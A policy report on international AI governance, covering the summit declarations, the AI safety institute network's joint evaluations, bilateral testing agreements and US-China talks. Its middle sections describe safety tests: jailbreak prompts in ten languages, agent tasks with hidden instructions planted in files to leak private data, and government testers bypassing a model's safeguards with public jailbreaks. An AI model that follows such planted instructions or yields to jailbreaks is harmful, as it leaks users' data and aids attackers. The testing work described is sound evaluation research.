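The New Delhi declaration contains nothing specific on frontier risk, and the words "frontier", "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. In a short section on secure and trusted AI, the governments say it is important to understand "potential security aspects" more deeply, and they recognise the value of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies. They do not mention the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which had come out about two weeks earlier.

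Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi text makes its reasons for refusing the Paris statement harder to credit, because the New Delhi text has no more practical detail on global governance and does no more to address the hard questions about national security. The American change of mind is easier to understand, because the New Delhi text relies on industry's own measures and its theme of spreading AI suited a government that was promoting exports. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) notes that American officials used the summit to present the details of their AI export programme.

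### Was dropping safety the price of a wider membership?

Critics of the shift focus on Paris, where it was most abrupt. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, complained that the organisers had pushed the scientific report into a side event and that the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". It also accused the summit of ignoring the Seoul promises entirely. This is slightly overstated, since the signatories did note the company commitments, but the summit did ignore the governments' own plan for thresholds.

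RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, similarly complained in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city. Meanwhile, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the president of the European Commission announced a €200 billion fund for AI in Europe. These sums were for rich countries, so the new emphasis on benefits was not only about helping poor ones.

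Others welcomed the change. An article published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade and development, conceded that the Paris statement was modest and that the loss of two key signatories could count as a diplomatic failure. It still called the summit a success for bringing clarity to the debate and shifting attention from AI safety towards innovation and the public good.

Another argument is that a framework has to offer skills, computing power or a share of the gains if it is to include most countries. Most have no company that builds frontier models, so they cannot make those models safer by changing their own laws, and they have little reason to send a minister to a summit that deals only with safety. The figures seem to support this argument.

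| Text | Countries | United States | Britain | China | On frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Substantial risks", undefined |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris statement | 58 | No | No | Yes | Notes earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi declaration | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

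But the hosts also changed whom they invited. Bletchley and Seoul were small meetings, while Paris drew participants from over 100 countries, so part of the growth probably reflects who attended. Some developing countries also took part in Seoul despite its talk of severe risks. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed a text that combined the threshold plan with a promise on capacity-building.

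The argument also doesn't explain why the United States turned down one text about benefits and endorsed another a year later. The United States seems to have cared more about how little the text might restrain its companies. If the New Delhi text had included a clause on thresholds, the United States might well have refused to endorse it, and perhaps other countries would have too.

The critics are right that the summits' main texts stopped addressing frontier risk, and the defenders are probably right that a focus on benefits attracts more countries. Seoul suggests that one text can cover both, at least for a few dozen governments. It is much less clear that 89 countries, including the United States and China, would have agreed to anything firm on risk.

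### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications set two priorities for it in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which are using AI for "prosperity and progress for all" and encouraging its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is therefore a stated aim again, though the announcement does not mention thresholds or severe risks. The Swiss have deliberately left the agenda open enough to adapt as the technology changes.

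The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She will help shape the summit's scientific and political direction and prepare possible outcomes. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society can take part in consultations beforehand. Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

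## The network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

While the summit texts moved away from frontier risk, government testers kept working on it through a network that grew out of the Seoul summit. The network began with the leaders' annex to the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, the ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared intent to take steps toward" a common scientific understanding of AI safety. The steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, creating evaluations together, and "the mutual strengthening of research, testing, and guidance capacities". The last item is capacity-building between testers, though the leaders did not use that term.

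The statement has no deadline and lists only possible steps, so its wording is no firmer than that of the ministers' plan for thresholds, agreed in Seoul a day later. Yet governments acted on the statement and let the threshold plan lapse, probably in part because some of them already had people to do the work. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted at the time that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had set up safety institutes since the Bletchley summit, and that the EU had created an AI Office with a safety unit.

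### The founding meeting

The network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent in Seoul and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but they were not among the ten. Kenya, the only member that is not a rich country, joined without having signed the statement.

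NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, described the results in a fact sheet. The US institute became the network's first chair, and the members chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-made images, sound and text that people could mistake for the real thing). The American aid agency USAID contributed $3.8 million of this for its partner countries, partly to build their capacity.

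The members also agreed that risk assessments should be reproducible, meaning that a second team can repeat one and reach the same result. Three members had just found this difficult to do.

### The joint exercises

The network ran three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, autumn 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
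| Language exercise, early 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in 10 languages |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), Britain (hacking), with Japan | Two unnamed models in each half | Tasks for AI agents, the first half in 9 languages |

In all three joint tests, the testers cared more about the methods than the models. The pilot used tests already too easy for a model like Llama, because the aim was to see whether institutes could work together on them.

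### Why two institutes got different scores

The pilot's maths test, GSM8K, is a public set of word problems for schoolchildren. Singapore's institute and the American institute tested the same Llama model on the same problems, but in the first results Singapore's reported that it got 89.9% of the answers right and the American institute reported 96.4%.

An invented problem shows how such a gap can arise. A baker fills 15 boxes with 12 rolls each and then drops 7 rolls. How many are left? The correct answer is 173.

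1. Each institute obtains a copy of the model. Companies that host models often compress them to save money, and a compressed copy can answer differently.
2. The institute writes the prompt. In the pilot, all the institutes put eight solved problems before each question and asked the model to reason step by step. The Americans and Singaporeans even used the same eight.
3. The model writes out its reasoning, up to a length that the institute has set. If it hits the limit just after working out that 15 times 12 is 180, it never gives an answer, and the institute marks it wrong.
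4. A small program, the parser, picks the final answer out of the model's text. Suppose the model ends with "173 rolls are left, enough for 14 full boxes." A parser that takes the last number will record 14.
5. Another program compares the recorded number with the answer key and counts the exact matches.

The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the length limits and the parsing, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Singapore's corrected score for the same model was 96.2%, after roughly one mark in sixteen changed.

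Britain's score was 94.8%, and its margin of error did not overlap with the American one. Britain may have used different solved problems in its prompts, which could account for the rest of the gap.

Differences this small would matter a great deal if governments ever agreed on thresholds. If a rule applied to any model that scored above 95% on some dangerous skill, this model would have been subject to it based on the American run but not on Singapore's first run.

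Scores varied even more on the reading test, SQuAD2.0, though not because of a bug. The test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether a model makes something up. Britain's score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and America's 82.7. The Americans asked the model to reason before answering and spent time improving their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones.

All of these scores are valid. The American score is closer to what the model can do when the user makes an effort, and the British score is closer to what a casual user would see. The American score is usually more useful for assessing dangerous abilities, since an attacker would also make an effort. The institutes concluded that testers should report a range of scores across different prompts and document their choices.

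Only the American institute ran the general knowledge test. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples in the prompts were all in English, so the test may have understated Llama's ability in the other languages. The members thought native speakers could help and relied on them in their next exercise.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

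*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine of the network's ten members, all but the United States, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The tests covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are tricks to make a model ignore its rules. The institutes translated them, and Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. People who knew the language also checked the responses, and their judgment overrode the AI model's when the two differed.

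On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, including in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. They were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of the models handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, unexpectedly, the English responses were worse than those in several other languages.

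The AI judge was an imperfect substitute for human annotators. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed about responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In one prompt, the user had a lock of a named person's hair and wanted to run a DNA test on it. The model gave some legal cautions along with practical advice. The AI judge accepted the response because of the cautions, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test. Because the judge's error rate varied by language, two institutes that relied on it alone could not safely compare their scores.

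A subtler problem was that laws differ between countries. One copyright prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese responses, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Helping someone copy it is therefore harmless there, but could break the law in a country with longer protection.

Vij and colleagues treat their results as indicative. They used one run per language and few annotators, and some translations were too literal.

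### Fraud, leaks and hacking by AI agents

The same nine members then tested agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this joint test the network's largest exercise so far.

For the half on fraud and data leaks, the testers used 156 tasks per language and simulated tools, so that an agent could "send" money without moving any. Some tasks were malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did not follow that instruction and did not refuse the real task. A few tasks were merely risky, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

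The better of the two models passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23%. Both figures are far below those in the language exercise, though the models and tasks were different. The AI judges also did worse, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language.

Canada's results in Farsi show that a good score can be misleading. When the user's request was harmless, the agents resisted hidden malicious orders better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that this was because the agents were worse at following orders in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

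Translation broke some of the tests. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code, the tool failed, and the testers learned nothing about the agent's safety.

For the hacking half, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on public sets of puzzles that require finding a hidden string of text. The models solved about 68% and 57% of the easier set, and about 11% and 8% of the professional set. The choice of puzzles affected the results more than any setting the testers varied. Doubling the limit on a model's output to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words) made almost no difference.

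Chance played a large part, however. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle, and on about half of the easier puzzles it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Running each puzzle only once could have produced a noticeably different list of solved puzzles. The test itself also had faults, including a puzzle that directed the model to "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which ruined four of the ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Some low scores may therefore understate what the models could do, which is dangerous in a test of hacking ability.

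### A new name and a new coordinator

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed that their network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

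*Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the network's renaming as part of a wider trend. Britain's institute had already become the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A government can support "measurement" without agreeing that AI might be catastrophic, and companies want to know both whether a product works and whether it is dangerous. The new name probably made it easier to keep the United States in the network.

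American officials have changed how they describe the network. At the founding meeting, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned against advancing AI as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences", TIME reported. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* said the American institute took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

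The members' work has changed less than this suggests, because they studied test methods from the start. But their 2026 publications show that their subject has narrowed.

### The shared methods of 2026

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it.

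The network (NAAIMES) finished its first full guide in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a program or another AI model can mark.

Much of its advice would have prevented the trouble in the pilot. Evaluators comparing models should always mark the answers in the same way. They need not always use the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. They should improve their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from a separate set, so that the prompts are not tuned to the questions used for scoring. They should also keep full logs and record which company hosted the model, its settings, and whether its safeguards were on.

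Two institutes could follow the whole guide and still report different scores, because it leaves most settings to the evaluator. But each could see from the other's records why the scores differed.

The guide leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. These tests matter most for the "severe risks" the ministers described in Seoul, such as help with biological weapons or escape from human oversight. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In July 2026 the network still had its ten original members.

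### No power over developers

The network is a forum, and none of its founding texts allows it to demand a model from a company, delay a release or punish anyone. Its joint exercises used models that the testers could get without such powers. All but one of the main models were open, so the institutes could download them. The most capable models are mostly closed, and developers decide how far outsiders may examine them before release. Outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Some institutes have better access than others through their own arrangements with companies or memoranda with each other.

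Members also differ in money and staff, which affects who does what. Singapore ran the tests for the whole language exercise. Only three members ran the hacking tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. France's institute wrote a separate piece for the network on what evaluators should prioritise when resources are short. The network's guide leaves that question open, so it is of little help to a small team that lacks the resources to do everything in it.

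### Did the smaller institutes gain skills?

Kenya's role in the joint tests grew with each exercise. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot, and the other members only gave input. In the language exercise, Kenya joined the other institutes in translating prompts and checking responses. In the agent exercise, it wrote ten fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, built the simulated tools for them, and helped to analyse the hacking results. Some of its tasks mentioned M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, which the team translating them into Hindi replaced with an Indian equivalent. So Kenya's testers also gave the others knowledge they lacked about how fraud works in a country where people pay by phone.

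South Korea and France also took on more, each running its own variations in the agent exercise. Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency for the language exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). By July 2026 it was contributing through its own AI safety institute, which it might well have set up without the network.

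The network learned from its mistakes. After the language exercise, it used two AI judges instead of one and hid their verdicts from the human annotators to avoid influencing them. Even Singapore's institute, a leading one, benefited, finding the faults in its maths test by comparing notes with the other two. It reports in *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* that it and its partner in a follow-up test both learned about test methods and running joint tests.

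This is decent evidence that the members gained experience, but most of it comes from the institutes themselves, and taking part in a test doesn't show that a member can run one. It also covers very few countries. India, Brazil and Nigeria are not members, though they can use the published guide and the prompts from the language exercise, which are free online. It would be stronger evidence of new capacity if Kenya's team ran a complete evaluation by itself and got a score that another institute could reproduce.

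## Bilateral agreements between safety institutes

Some members of the network also cooperate in pairs. Two governments that trust each other can share things that a group of ten would not, such as results on biological weapons or access to unreleased models. Britain has made several bilateral agreements, including those with the United States in April 2024, Canada in May 2024 (renewed in October 2026) and Norway in November 2026.

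### What Britain and the United States promised

Michelle Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, five months after their governments announced the two institutes. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum's main points but does not include the full text.

Almost every promise in the summary begins with "intend to". The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, collaborate on research, "explore" staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. Only the last promise includes a number, and it was easy to keep, since the network's pilot exercise on Llama later that year would have been enough.

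The institutes also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", as far as national laws, regulations and contracts allow. The exception for contracts is important because a developer can give the British institute access to a model on condition that the results stay there. The institute can then refuse to share them with its American counterpart and still comply with the memorandum.

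### The joint tests of unreleased models

By the end of 2024 the institutes had jointly tested two models before their release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

In practice, each institute ran its own tests, and the two then helped each other improve their methods and interpret the results. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure for o1 in their technical report:

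1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a small "development set" of tasks and read the results to find faults.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the simulated computers that the model worked in.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They found more faults, and went back to the development set to fix them.
5. They ran the full set again, wrote up the results and gave their initial findings to OpenAI before the release.

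The faults mattered because the early version of o1 often made errors when using software tools. Without the fixes, the testers would have mistaken those errors for a lack of hacking skill.

The table compares each new model with the best of the earlier models that the same institute tested.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best earlier model | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
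| US: 40 public hacking puzzles | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The exception is o1's score on the British hacking tasks, which is 36% in NIST's summary but 46% in the technical report. The higher figure would put o1 level with the best earlier model instead of well behind it.

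For o1, the hacking scores count a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. This is appropriate because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. When the US institute averaged over single attempts instead, o1's score fell from 45% to 35%.

The American and British institutes' hacking tests gave different results for both models. Compared with the best earlier model, Claude did slightly worse on the American puzzles and somewhat better on the British tasks, while o1 did clearly better on the American puzzles and no better on the British tasks. Some of this difference is noise, since Claude's 32.5% on the 40 American puzzles was only one puzzle short of the earlier model's 35%. But o1 also solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the earlier models had solved, so its lead on the American set probably reflects a real skill that the British tasks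 exercised less. A government with only one of these results would have been too confident in it, which is a decent argument for having two institutes test the same model.

The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. The US institute got past them in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and the UK institute found that it could do so routinely. NIST notes that other AI systems had the same weakness, and it does not report any changes Anthropic made as a result.

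Only the American institute published its biology results for Claude and o1; the British institute withheld its own. Claude scored well below human experts on most sets of research questions, but sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialised biology software. The software also helped o1, especially with DNA and protein sequences.

US AISI and UK AISI warn against reading their results as a judgment on whether a model is safe to release. They had limited time, they spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The tests gave both governments an early look at what the models could do and gave the developers free expert criticism, but neither institute could have stopped a release.

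### After the change of government in Washington

On 18 September 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a broad memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Both countries' AI institutes had dropped "safety" from their names by then, and the word does not appear in the deal's passage on AI. The text, which the White House published as a *Memorandum of Understanding*, sets out "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" for the institutes. They are to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most advanced models, and exchange staff.

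*President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the White House announcement, described this as strengthening and refocusing the partnership. "Refocusing" is fair, but the case for "strengthening" is weaker, although an aim to exchange staff is firmer than an aim to explore exchanges. The deal creates no legal obligations and commits no funding, and either side can leave on an agreed date or, failing agreement, with 180 days' notice. It also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal, so a tariff dispute could delay cooperation on AI testing.

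The UK and US institutes continued to test AI systems. In September 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute welcomed accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of how both institutes were helping them find and fix weaknesses in their systems. In July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and this time they published joint results. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

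The institutes gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying in either test.

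This work was fast and useful. It was also politically easy because neither government had any reason to protect a Chinese company, whereas work on American models was harder.

### Seventeen days without new American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and gave the reason as "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. This was the second time in a month that it had not submitted a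 model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Relations between the two governments were otherwise good. That same week, they announced a partnership on military AI (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026).

The Trump administration soon reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported the reversal on 12 October, citing a Telegraph report from the day before. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), the British institute had gone 17 days without access.

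The White House's request does not seem to have broken any promise in the 2024 memorandum, at least as the summary describes it. The two institutes had agreed to share information, but not that American companies would give Britain access to their models. The only test they had promised was of a publicly available model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that British access to unreleased models depended on the companies' goodwill, because the British institute has no legal power to demand them. The request was enough to pause that access.

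The interruption lasted only seventeen days and ended in Britain's favour, which can be read as reassuring. But a delay of that length could take up much of the testing period if a developer gives testers only a few weeks with a model before release. Britain is also one of the closest allies of the United States, so other countries could expect less favourable treatment.

### Britain and Canada

Two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain renewed its partnership with Canada. The two countries had signed a memorandum on computing power in January 2024 (UK government, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*, 2024) and formed a partnership on the science of AI safety that May.

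According to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), the May agreement provided for a new secondment scheme (temporary transfers of staff), shared priority access to Britain's new computing resource, and a joint research programme on "systemic AI safety". The capacity-building promises made at the summits did not include this kind of access to computing, though here it went from one rich country to another.

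The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the new agreement, which covers standards, information-sharing and technical cooperation.

| Area | What the governments will do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Collaborate on AI security standards that work in both countries | Which standards come first, since they are still to identify priorities |
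| Information-sharing | Improve their arrangements, partly through Five Eyes channels, and share lessons on resilience at home | What they will share, and how soon |
| Technical cooperation | Set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, new risks and test methods | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which they are only "exploring" |

The regular exchanges are the firmest item on the list, because outsiders could in principle ask whether they had begun. But the governments did not say how often the exchanges would take place, so an annual video call would satisfy the text. Most of the commitments are worded with "will", which in British drafting usually marks a political promise rather than a legal obligation.

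The renewed text is weaker on staff exchanges than the old one. It treats the 2024 secondment scheme only as something to explore. The announcement omits the priority access to computing power and the joint research programme, though both may be continuing under the older agreement. A government would normally mention a successful secondment scheme when renewing the partnership, so the scheme probably achieved little.

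The British and Canadian governments intend to use "appropriate" Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting" on AI. Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing arrangement between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. This provision is new and may be the most useful part of the agreement, because Five Eyes members already have secure networks, staff with security clearances, and rules about who may see what.

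If Canadian testers discovered a way to make a popular model write working attacks on hospital equipment, they could not publish the method because criminals would read it, and a description vague enough to publish would not help British hospitals much. With a secure channel, they could send the method to people in London who can warn the hospitals and the developer. The five countries have already used their computer security partnership to issue public warnings about AI. In June 2026 they jointly urged organisations to act on the fast-changing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

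Only four of the safety network's ten members belong to Five Eyes. If institutes share their most important findings through Five Eyes, the other six, including France, Japan and Kenya, may receive less detail or nothing.

### Britain and Norway

Norway is not in the network of safety institutes, and its agreement with Britain is much broader than the other two. On 12 November 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement of intent, which Britain published as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The six areas are:

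- computing infrastructure and new AI hardware
- military AI, through closer work between a British taskforce and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI
- AI security and testing, through the British institute and a Norwegian body called AI Norway
- international governance of AI, including standards and capacity-building
- policies that support AI research and business
- the combination of AI with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics

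Only the third area concerns the work of safety institutes. The two bodies would share good testing practice and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, and would involve the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. This would let Norway learn from experienced testers without joining the network.

The ministers "committed to explore collaboration in the following potential areas". This wording is heavily hedged, and they could meet the commitment by exploring all six areas without acting on any of them.

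The agreement mentions capacity-building once, at the end of the item on governance. The ministers want to identify opportunities for British and Norwegian "initiatives to reinforce cooperation across multilateral fora, international standards and capacity-building". They do not specify whose capacity, though they most likely meant that of poorer countries, since the item concerns international cooperation. The text names no country and no sum of money. This is one of the few mentions of capacity-building in such agreements, and it is hard to see how anyone in a poorer country could use it.

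The statement is clearly not legally binding. It expresses the participants' intentions and "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Under the International Law Commission's draft conclusions, such wording is normally enough to establish that a text is non-binding, and nothing else in the statement contradicts it. The ministers also made any cooperation subject to each side's laws, policies and available resources, so either government could cite a tight budget as a reason not to cooperate. They named the two ministries that will coordinate the work.

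### Why governments like this form

The most practical advantage is speed. The US–UK memorandum took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and the first joint test of an unreleased model followed within seven months. Governments would normally have had to involve their legislatures before a treaty came into force. Donelan informed Parliament of the memorandum on 16 April, fifteen days after signing it (UK Parliament, 2024).

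Skipping the vote weakened democratic oversight only modestly, because the memorandum created no legal duties and spent no money beyond what Parliament had already granted. Keeping the full text secret is a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether the institutes have done everything they promised. Withholding test results is much easier to justify, since a detailed account of how a model helps with biology could be useful to someone building a weapon.

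Trust also allows these agreements to be short. Britain, Canada and the United States have exchanged military and intelligence secrets for decades, so their safety institutes didn't have to negotiate from scratch how to handle sensitive files. The United States and China, as rivals, have no such practice, which is partly why their arrangements look so different.

Pairs without Britain work together too, as Singapore's institute and its partner did in their follow-up test on data leaks.

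### Who gets left out

A bilateral agreement is usually an exchange, and the countries with the most to offer get the best terms. The Cabinet Office presents the Canadian partnership as combining Canada's strength in research with Britain's expertise in testing. Norway has clean energy and computing infrastructure. A country with no safety institute, large computers or frontier developer has little to offer, though it would gain the most from help. Britain has agreements with the United States, Canada and Norway, none of which is a developing country.

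Cavanaugh and Camilleri, however, give some evidence that a strong institute can spread skills abroad. They write that ten other countries have set up bodies like the British institute, often with British help, and that several national institutes use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. But their examples are France and Japan, which could have afforded to set up institutes without help, and free software helps only those who have engineers to run it.

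Bilateral agreements also scale badly. To connect every pair of members in a ten-member network, governments would need 45 separate agreements, each with its own wording and exceptions.

Agreements may also lapse when a government changes, though so far they have survived better than one might expect. The US–UK partnership has outlasted the governments that signed it on both sides, and Burnham's government renewed the Canadian agreement that Sunak's had made. But the Americans gave the US–UK partnership a different mission, and an office outside the two institutes later cut off the supply of new models for a while.

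Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute should rely less on early access and do more work in areas such as verification, where it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not replace what the institute loses when access stops, because the institute cannot find dangerous abilities in models it is not allowed to test. Britain could pass a law obliging developers to hand over models, but if the US government told the same companies not to, they would have to choose which government to disobey, and the largest of them are American.

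## The talks and incident channel between the United States and China

The United States and China lack the trust that Britain and its allies rely on, and each sees the other as its main competitor in AI. Since 2024 they have held a few meetings, issued some short statements, and promised to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Most of this is based on announcements that each government wrote separately.

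### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss military uses of AI while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted to politics and trade.

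The two countries had more success in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each declared that people must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. As MacCarthy and Schonander explain, neither country made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, so diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. However, neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command to check that it is keeping its promise.

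MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to repair their systems, but included no Chinese institutions and refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. DigiChina's specialist forum, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, treated the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

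US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating an incident channel in these meetings. Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit a few days later.

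### The September texts side by side

The White House published the American text late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both AI passages, each three sentences long.

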